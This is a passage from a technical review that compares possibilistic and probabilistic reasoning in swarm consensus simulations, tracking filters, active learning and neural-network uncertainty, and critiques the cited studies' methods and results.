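A reading of 1/6 is strong evidence that the sampled option is not the best, yet both kinds of agent count it in the option's favour. No reading can count against the option it comes from, so an agent who kept visiting the worst option would become convinced that it was the best. The probabilistic agents are also much more overconfident about good readings. They do not learn from likelihoods by Bayes' rule, so their failures are not evidence against an agent who does.

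The mismatch in ratios starts to matter with the second reading, because product fusion multiplies the ratios. The table gives the chance that an agent will pick an option other than 4 next time if it starts out ignorant and receives noise-free readings of 4/6 from option 4. The last row uses the plausibility transform, which would have kept the possibilistic ratio of 3 to 1.

| Method | After 1 reading | After 2 | After 10 |
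|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility, Frank's rule (θ = 20) | 27% | 24% | 17% |
| Possibility, product rule | 27% | 9% | 0.001% |
| Probability, as simulated | 27% | 3% | below 0.000001% |
| Probability, 3-to-1 evidence | 57% | 31% | 0.007% |

After two readings, the simulated probabilistic agent has almost stopped exploring, while the possibilistic agent still explores a quarter of the time. If both received evidence in the same ratio, however, the probabilistic agent would explore more at this stage. After ten readings, only Frank's rule leaves any real chance of a change. Combining possibility grades by the product rule leaves almost as little chance as using probabilities.

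### Certainty from one noisy reading

Another problem is that readings are capped at 1. When noise pushes a reading above 1, both kinds of evidence give every other option zero. With noise of 0.3, this happens to 29% of readings from the best option, 13% from the second best and 5% from the third.

While the agents are still sampling all five options about equally, roughly one reading in ten is conclusive in this way, and about 40% of conclusive readings support a wrong option. At an evidence rate of 5%, the population takes five readings per step, so the first agent becomes certain after about two steps on average.

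Because product fusion preserves zeros, an agent with one conclusive reading from option 4 stays certain of option 4 and passes that certainty to every undecided agent it meets. When two agents who are certain of different options meet, product fusion gives no result, and Lawry and colleagues do not say how their simulation handles this case. Under additive normalisation, both agents return to complete ignorance.

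Some of the wrong agreements may therefore come from how extreme readings were treated. Testing a cap slightly below 1 would have shown how many. The contrast would also have been smaller if the possibilistic agents had used ratio normalisation, which preserves zeros too.

### How θ affects accuracy

Lawry and colleagues varied θ at an evidence rate of 5%, with no noise and with noise of 0.3. Accuracy broadly increased with θ in both cases, which they link to the lower conflict that a higher θ produces. They chose θ = 20 for the remaining experiments.

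The effect of θ on repeated readings suggests another reason. Under the product rule, ten noise-free readings of 1/6 from the worst option lower its rivals' grades to 0.16. A single reading of 5/6 from the best option lowers its rivals' grades by about as much. With θ = 20, the ten poor readings lower the grades only to 0.72. A high θ makes the result depend more on how good an option looked and less on how often agents visited it, which is useful when a population tends to revisit options it already favours.

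Without noise, two readings of option 4 are enough to keep one reading of option 5 from putting option 5 in the lead, both for the simulated probabilistic agents and for possibilistic agents with the product rule. With θ = 20 it takes 29 readings, and with the minimum no number is enough. This protection against a well-visited second-best option comes from the intersection rule, and replacing probabilities with possibility grades would not provide it on its own.

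The choice of θ also makes the comparison uneven. Lawry and colleagues tuned it at an evidence rate of 5% and noise of 0.3, one of the settings where the possibilistic agents then outperformed the probabilistic ones. They left the exponent of product fusion at 1. In the earlier pooling simulations by Lee and colleagues, 1 was the best exponent for pairs at evidence rates of 4% or more, but those agents never received a reading that favoured the wrong hypothesis. *Probability Pooling for Dependent Agents in Collective Learning* (2020) later found that when noise is high and evidence scarce, the conditions in which the possibilistic agents had done better, probabilistic agents do best if they assume some positive dependence between their beliefs, which makes agreement between them count for less. The 2019 comparison has no probabilistic agents tuned in this way, so the size of the possibilistic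 agents' advantage over well-tuned probabilistic agents remains unknown.

### What the calculus itself contributes

The evidence ratios, the limit on readings and the choice of θ could all be changed without altering either theory, but the response to conflict is harder to reproduce.

In possibility theory, an ignorant agent gives every option a grade of 1. Combining another agent's grades with 1 leaves them unchanged, so an ignorant agent conflicts with nobody. A shortfall appears only when two agents each have evidence against the other's favourite. Additive normalisation can therefore respond to conflict without penalising agents for meeting an ignorant one.

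An obvious probabilistic imitation fails on this point. It multiplies the two distributions as before, but then spreads the missing probability equally over the five options instead of rescaling the products. Suppose an agent that gives option 5 a probability of 26/30, or about 0.87, meets an ignorant agent. The products sum to only 1/5, and spreading the other 4/5 equally reduces the probability of option 5 to 0.33, because the calculation treats the ignorant agent's flat distribution as a conflicting opinion.

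Probabilistic agents could instead allow for faulty sources, as in the example of the stuck sensor, but they would then have to store and exchange more than one number per option. Possibility theory's advantage in this task is therefore that it needs fewer numbers. Five grades are enough to represent both what an agent favours and how much of the question is still open.

### The same task with belief functions

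*Evidence Propagation and Consensus Formation in Noisy Environments* (Crosscombe, Lawry and Bartashevich, 2019) reports a cleaner test, which uses belief functions throughout, keeps the evidence fixed and changes only how conflict is handled. Its 100 agents receive the same kind of evidence as the possibilistic agents, with a weight equal to the reading on the sampled option and the rest on the set of all options. They also use the pignistic transform to choose what to sample, and one pair of agents meets in each step. Each run ends when the population converges, or after 5,000 steps if it has not.

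The four rules they compared treat conflicting weight differently. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest. Yager's rule moves it to the set of all options. Dubois and Prade's rule moves it to the union of the two sets that conflict. The averaging rule simply averages the weights. With three options, of quality 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the average belief in the best option at the end was:

| Rule | Evidence rate 1%, no noise | 1%, noise 0.3 | 5%, no noise | 5%, noise 0.3 |
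|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yager | 0.97 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.96 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Dempster | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Averaging | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Comparing the three rules gives better evidence than the comparison with probability that turning conflict into imprecision improves accuracy under noise. At an evidence rate of 5%, noise lowers accuracy by 0.17 under Dempster's rule and by 0.01 under the two rules that keep the conflict. At 1%, the three rules perform similarly, and noise lowers accuracy under all of them.

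Dempster's rule, the closest relative of product fusion here, was about 10% ahead of Yager's and of Dubois and Prade's at the lowest evidence rates, from 0.001 to 0.006, but it got worse as evidence became more plentiful. At rates above 0.3, the agents' average belief in the best option under Dempster's rule was below 0.8. When every agent received a reading at every step, the population split into groups that were each certain of a different option. The evidence rate had the opposite effect in the comparison with probability, where product fusion did better than its possibilistic rival when evidence was plentiful.

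The way a simulation treats agents who are certain of their beliefs may be part of the explanation. In Crosscombe and colleagues' simulation, two agents who completely contradict each other keep their own beliefs, so groups that are certain of different options can never reach agreement. The studies also differ in the number of options and the length of the runs, so the crossover at an evidence rate of 0.2 may not be a general boundary between methods that discard conflict and methods that keep it.

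More options made the task harder because, as Crosscombe and colleagues note, the options' qualities then lie closer together. With ten options, an evidence rate of 5% and no noise, the average belief in the best option was 0.92 under Yager's rule and 0.61 under Dubois and Prade's. An agent that uses belief functions may also need weights for 1,023 sets when there are ten options, whereas a possibility distribution needs ten grades. Crosscombe and colleagues suggest possibility theory as a way to avoid needing so many weights.

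Such results depend on details of the simulation. *Evidence Propagation and Consensus Formation in Noisy Environments* (Crosscombe and Lawry, 2019), an extended abstract from earlier that year, reported that Yager's rule stayed at about 0.3 at every noise level, for the same three options and an evidence rate of 5%. In the full paper, the rule performs best. Its acknowledgements credit Bartashevich with helping to find a fundamental problem in an earlier version.

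### Imprecision, evidence and speed in later swarms

*A model of multi-agent consensus for vague and uncertain beliefs* (Crosscombe and Lawry, 2016) had already resolved conflict between agents by making their beliefs vaguer. In its model, a proposition can be true, false or borderline, and two agents who firmly disagree about it compromise on borderline. Agents who combined such compromises with direct evidence reached a shared opinion faster, and closer to the truth, than agents who used evidence alone.

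Changing the form of the evidence can also help probabilistic agents. In *Negative updating applied to the best-of-n problem with noisy qualities*, Lee, Lawry and Winfield (2021) kept product fusion with an exponent of 1 but had each agent compare two options and lower the probability of the one with the worse reading. They tested the method on five small wheeled robots choosing among seven sites, and then in larger simulations. Their preliminary results suggest that product fusion can withstand sensor noise with this kind of evidence, even in small populations, because the robots can correct each other's errors. They did not compare the method with a possibilistic one.

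In *Imprecise evidence in social learning*, Liu, Crosscombe and Lawry (2024) isolated the effect of imprecision in the evidence. Their 100 simulated agents must work out which of eight propositions are true. This gives 256 possible states, and each agent's belief is the set of states it has not ruled out. Two agents who meet keep the states they both allow, or pool all their states if they have none in common. An observation gets each proposition wrong with a fixed probability, the error rate. An agent can accept every state that differs from the observation on at most h propositions, instead of only the state observed.

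With an error rate of 0.3, an observation is right about all eight propositions only 6% of the time. Allowing up to two differences widens the evidence from one state to 37 and raises the chance that it includes the truth to 55%. Allowing three gives 93 states and 81%. The best values of h in the simulations rose with the error rate:

| Error rate | Best h |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 or 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 or 2 |
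| 0.3 | 2 or 3 |
| 0.4 | 3 or 4 |

Too much imprecision again lowered accuracy, because the evidence then excluded too little. Frequent meetings also lowered accuracy when evidence was scarce. With an error rate of 0.3 and h = 2, agents who rarely met took 100 to 300 steps to agree and were almost always right, even with little evidence. Agents who met at nearly every step agreed within 20 steps, with an accuracy of about 0.8. This matches Lawry and colleagues' explanation for the wrong agreements among probabilistic agents, even though the beliefs in this model contain no probabilities. Premature agreement is therefore a risk for any population that combines beliefs much faster than it gathers evidence.

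Imprecision does not always slow agreement, however. In simulations of five robots classifying eight locations, the robots took about 1,200 seconds to agree with h = 0 and about 800 seconds with h = 3, and they were also more accurate with h = 3. The possibilistic agents may therefore be slow at high evidence rates because of how they handle conflict. In *Imprecise belief fusion improves multi-agent social learning*, Liu, Lawry and Crosscombe (2025) moved the imprecision from the evidence to the meetings between agents. They found that some imprecision there improves accuracy across a range of conditions when the population starts with a strong bias towards false beliefs.

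Swarms can also slow agreement without measuring ignorance. *Collective Ranking of Environmental Signals through Gaussian Belief Propagation* (2026) describes a comparison by Shan and Mostaghim in which robots had to rank all the options by quality. Some robots combined their beliefs, while others voted by Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in each robot's ranking. Voting was more resistant to noise and coped better with larger swarms, but it took longer and left the robots' final opinions more scattered. Shan and Mostaghim attribute the difference to positive feedback when robots combine beliefs, which can lock a swarm onto a wrong option before it has enough evidence.

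## Comparisons in tracking, active learning and prediction

Agents in a swarm may count the same reading many times, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result is due to possibility theory. A single learner can avoid this problem by using each observation once. Researchers have compared single possibilistic and probabilistic learners at tracking moving objects, choosing which examples to learn from and recognising unfamiliar inputs. Most of their systems use the version of Bayes' rule that replaces the sum with a maximum. Houssineau co-wrote most of the studies.

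### How a filter predicts and corrects

A filter estimates a state that changes over time, such as the position of a walker who is moving along a path. It repeats two steps:

1. **Predict:** move the current estimate forward using a model of the motion, and widen it to allow for errors in the model.
2. **Correct:** combine the prediction with a new measurement.

The Kalman filter, published in 1960, does this without approximation when the motion and measurements are linear and all errors follow bell curves. Suppose the walker's estimated position has a variance of 4 and the motion adds a variance of 1, so the prediction has a variance of 5. If the prediction is 110 metres and a measurement with variance 5 gives 114, the filter weights the two equally, so the new estimate is 112 metres, with a variance of 2.5.

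A possibilistic filter predicts by finding the most plausible route to each new position x:

π(x) = the largest value, over earlier positions y, of π(y) × (the grade of moving from y to x).

*Target tracking in the framework of possibility theory* (Ristic, Houssineau and Arulampalam, 2019) compares this with the probabilistic version, which integrates over y instead. With bell-shaped grades, both give the same result. If the walker ends up a distance d from the prediction, the most plausible explanation attributes 4/5 of d to error in the earlier estimate and 1/5 to the motion. Multiplying the two grades gives exp(−d²/10), a bell curve with variance 5.

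In *Smoothing and filtering with a class of outer measures*, Houssineau and Bishop (2017) derived the Kalman filter's equations in this way from weaker assumptions. For linear problems with bell-shaped errors, the probabilistic and possibilistic filters therefore give the same estimate and variance at every step. They differ only in the certainty they assign to propositions, as the Bayesian and possibilistic agents did for a coin's bias after many tosses.

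### Tracking with a wrong or incomplete model

Ristic and colleagues summarise an earlier comparison of a possibilistic and a probabilistic filter, using a sensor that measured a target's direction but not its distance. The filters performed identically when their models were correct. When the model of the motion or the sensor was wrong, the possibilistic filter was consistently less likely to diverge, or lose the target. The summary doesn't give the divergence rates. A probabilistic filter can also guard against a wrong model by assuming larger errors, so the strongest test would include one tuned this way.

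Ristic and colleagues' own filter also estimates whether a target is present, and it can work when the sensor's detection rate is known only as a range. Suppose the rate is between 0.5 and 0.9, and three scans in a row find nothing. The filter could give each missed detection a grade of 0.5, the highest probability that the range allows. If presence and absence both start at grade 1, the grade of presence falls to 0.5³, or 0.125. A Bayesian who assumes a rate of 0.9 would multiply the odds of presence by 0.001, and one with a flat prior over the range would multiply them by 0.039. The possibilistic filter needs no prior over the rate, but it is slower to indicate that a target has gone.

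A tracker can also use both theories. *Decentralised possibilistic inference with applications to target tracking* (2022) uses probability for measurement noise and false alarms, and possibility for the target's motion and prior information.

### The possibilistic ensemble filter

For systems with many variables or irregular motion, such as the atmosphere, engineers often use an ensemble Kalman filter. It represents the estimate as a set of sample states, uses the model to move each one forward in time, adds random noise and computes the mean and spread. It then shifts the samples towards the measurement. Small ensembles tend to underestimate the spread, so users often inflate it by an amount they have to tune.

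Kimchaiwong, Houssineau and Johansen (2024), in *Redesigning the ensemble Kalman filter with a dedicated model of epistemic uncertainty*, changed the procedure as follows:

1. Place one point at the most plausible state, with grade 1. Draw the others at random and give each the grade of its location. The points keep these grades throughout.
2. Move every point with the model, without adding noise. The first point still has the highest grade, so it remains the best estimate.
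3. Fit the narrowest bell-shaped possibility distribution that is at least as high as every point's grade.
4. Stretch the points away from the centre by a calculated amount to allow for errors in the model.
5. Correct with the measurement, using the formulas of a standard method called the square-root ensemble filter.

For one variable with centre c, the variance in step 3 is the largest value of (x − c)² / (−2 log π(x)) among the other points. Suppose the centre is 10 and the variance is 4, so points at 8 and 12 have grade 0.607. If the model turns x into x²/10, the centre stays at 10 and the points move to 6.4 and 14.4. The formula then gives variances of 13.0 and 19.4, and the filter uses the larger. An exact probabilistic calculation gives a mean of 10.4 and a variance of 16.3.

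Kimchaiwong and colleagues tested the filter on simulated systems with up to 64 variables. In a linear system with every variable measured, its estimates and variances were at least 10,000 times closer to the exact Kalman filter's than those of the square-root filter. The gap between the two filters was much smaller when error was measured against the true state, because even the exact filter makes errors. The unscented Kalman filter, a probabilistic method that places its points by formula instead of at random, came even closer to the exact Kalman filter's results.

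The possibilistic filter's advantage mattered more when only one of five variables was measured. The standard ensemble filters then had larger errors than the exact filter but gave smaller variances, while the possibilistic filter stayed close to it on both. In a nonlinear test based on a simplified model of the atmosphere, the possibilistic, square-root and unscented filters were about equally accurate when every variable was measured, but the possibilistic filter again beat the square-root filter when only one of five was measured.

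These tests provide little evidence about ignorance, because Kimchaiwong and colleagues drew the data from the probability distributions that the standard filters assume. Much of the gain probably comes from avoiding random noise in the prediction step, which the unscented filter also does. A more distinctive benefit appears when users set weak correlations between variables to zero. Step 3 then widens the distribution to compensate, with no tuning and little loss of accuracy.

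The filter's main drawback is the amount of computation it requires. A single run with 64 variables took more than 30 minutes, and the filter needs more points than there are variables. Engineers often use ensembles because computing with that many points is impractical.

### Whether possibility narrows to probability

Jah (2026), in *The Geometry of Knowing*, proposes that possibilistic reasoning becomes probabilistic as ignorance shrinks. The main theorem concerns the expected value of a quantity, computed from the possibility grades. It makes four assumptions:

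1. The weighted sets behind each possibility distribution are nested, which is always true.
2. The ignorance gap shrinks to zero for all propositions together.
3. The grades converge to a probability density.
4. One function with a finite integral bounds all the grades.

The expected value then converges to the ordinary expected value under that density. The proof uses the highest and lowest expected values that the grades allow. These differ by at most a fixed multiple of the largest ignorance gap, so they converge as the gap shrinks to zero.

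The second assumption is much stronger than it looks, because it requires the limit to be certainty about a single state, with no randomness left. The ignorance gap of A is the smaller of the possibilities of A and "not A", so it is zero for every proposition only if one state has grade 1 and all the others have grade 0. For a continuous quantity, the assumptions contradict each other, since grades that vanish everywhere except at one point cannot converge to a density with a total of 1.

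In Jah's example, three measurements of a quantity between 0 and 1 narrow the fully possible values to the range from 0.26 to 0.36. Jah's measure of average ignorance falls from 1 to 0.075, but the statement "the quantity is below 0.31" still has possibility 1 and necessity 0, so its ignorance gap, the difference between the two, is still 1.

A second theorem compares the unscented Kalman filter with Jah's filter, which spreads points over the plausible region and removes those that do not fit the measurement. Jah assumes that the possibility distribution converges to a bell curve, that the region's shape converges to the matching covariance, that measurements are linear, and that noise is additive and bell-shaped. He concludes that the two filters then agree approximately as the number of points goes to infinity.

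However, Jah's filter combines grades by the minimum, which adds standard deviations instead of variances. For the walker, standard deviations of 2 and 1 give 3, while the Kalman filter gives √5, about 2.24. The proof replaces this operation with the ordinary probabilistic one, so it does not establish the agreement. Jah also denies that the unscented filter is a limiting case of the possibilistic one and describes the two as optimal solutions to different problems. Houssineau and Bishop's result is a firmer link to the Kalman filter and does not require ignorance to disappear.

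Jah then compares the two filters on a simulated satellite over two days, in a scenario from the companion paper *The Epistemic Support-Point Filter* (2026). In one run, the satellite makes an unmodelled 10-metre-per-second manoeuvre after about a day, and one ground station's distance readings develop a 20-metre error. Both filters end with an error of about 1 metre, with or without the disturbance, but they report very different uncertainty. After recovery, the unscented filter's variance shows no sign of the disturbance, while the possibilistic filter's ignorance measure and number of rejected points continue to fluctuate.

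The evidence is mixed for Jah's description of the possibilistic filter as "epistemically honest". The unscented filter was overconfident even without the disturbance, since its prediction errors regularly exceeded a limit they should exceed only 5% of the time. But the possibilistic filter's ignorance measure stayed near 0.8 throughout the same run, above Jah's threshold of 0.5 for trusting a probabilistic filter. Applying that threshold would have meant rejecting a filter that was accurate to a metre. Jah also credits the possibilistic filter with an early warning at about 0.8 days, but the disturbance began at about 1.0 days, so the warning could not have been a response to it.

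### Choosing what to observe

In active learning, a learner chooses which examples a person should label, and tries to become accurate with as few labels as possible. *Improving Active Learning with a Bayesian Representation of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Thomas and Houssineau, 2024) used a Gaussian process, a model that gives each input a score with a bell-shaped uncertainty around it. With two labels, a positive score makes one label more probable and a negative score the other. The possibilistic and probabilistic versions of the model have the same centres and variances, so any difference in results comes from how the learner chooses its next example.

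The usual rule, least confidence, picks the input whose leading label has the lowest predicted probability. Thomas and Houssineau propose two alternatives. The first picks the input with the lowest necessity that the leading label is the more probable one. For a score with centre c and standard deviation s, this necessity is 1 − exp(−c²/(2s²)). The second adds the upper probabilities of the labels, subtracts 1, and picks the input with the highest result.

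Two inputs show how the rules differ:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the score | 0.2 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.1 | 1 |
| Predicted probability of the leading label | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Necessity that it is the more probable label | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Sum of upper probabilities, minus 1 | 0.003 | 0.175 |

The least-confidence rule picks A, where there is already enough evidence that the labels are nearly balanced, while both possibilistic rules pick B, where one more label could change the learner's prediction.

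Thomas and Houssineau tested the rules on 11 datasets, with 25 to 50 queries per run. On the eight datasets with two labels, the necessity rule had the best average rank for final accuracy, 1.37, followed by the upper-probability rule at 2.00 and least confidence at 2.12. BALD, a Bayesian rule that selects inputs for which plausible models give different predictions, had 3.75. The gains in accuracy were small. The largest gain over the best competing rule was on sonar recordings, where the upper-probability rule reached a median of 82.5% and least confidence 80%, a difference of two examples in a test set of 80. On vehicle data, the necessity rule and least confidence tied at 95%. When they scored accuracy over the whole run instead of at the end, least confidence ranked slightly ahead of the upper-probability rule.

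With two labels, a Bayesian could make the same choices as the necessity rule by picking the input whose score is most likely to have the opposite sign from its centre. That probability also depends only on the ratio of c to s, so it ranks the inputs in the same order. Thomas and Houssineau did not include this rule in their comparison. They also left out methods that estimate how a new label would improve predictions for all inputs, because those need more computation.

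### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Neural networks often give confident predictions for inputs unlike anything in their training data. A Bayesian remedy is to average the predictions of many plausible networks, and a common way to approximate this is to train several networks separately and combine them as an ensemble. Evidential methods need less computation because they train a single network to estimate the amount of evidence for each class.

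Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, derive one of these less computationally demanding methods, DAPPr, from possibility theory. It grades each setting of a network's parameters by its relative likelihood. A prediction for an input then gets the highest grade of any setting that produces it. Computing this grade exactly is impractical, so Ni and colleagues assume that a large network can change its prediction for one training example without fitting the others worse. The grade of a prediction for that example then depends only on the probability it gives to the correct label. They train a second network to approximate these grades. Its output works like a count of observations for each class, and a low total indicates ignorance.

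They measured how well each method separates familiar from unfamiliar images, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | DAPPr | Best evidential rival | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | House numbers | 91.7 | 91.2 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | House numbers | 73.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.0 |
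| Bird species | Places | 59.4 | 55.7 | 47.2 |
| Bird species | Textures | 67.8 | 67.8 | 71.3 |

DAPPr is therefore competitive, but it is not the best method on every test. The strongest evidential alternative on CIFAR-100, F-EDL, needs extra network layers, and an ensemble needs several networks. An ensemble of DAPPr networks usually did better than an ordinary ensemble. In a test with the language model Mistral 7B, DAPPr was better than the evidential methods at recognising questions from unfamiliar sets, although the best of them, IB-EDL, had better calibrated confidence. As Ni and colleagues added training data, DAPPr's reported ignorance fell steadily, while the original evidential method's sometimes rose.

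It is less clear how much of this success comes from possibility theory. The training objective penalises the second network for grades that are too high but not for grades that are too low, so it does not discourage overconfidence. Ni and colleagues therefore add a penalty on evidence for incorrect classes. Without this penalty, the bird-trained network's average score on unfamiliar images fell from 72.2 to 53.7, below the 62.4 of an ordinary network. The same penalty ruined the accuracy of the original evidential method, so it does not improve every method.

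The derivation also does not explain why the network should recognise when an input is unfamiliar. If a large network can change its answer for one input without affecting its fit to the training data, it can do so for any input outside that data. Every prediction would then have grade 1, whether the input is a new photograph of a bird or one of a kitchen. The difference in reported ignorance between the two must come from how the trained network generalises, which the theory does not describe.
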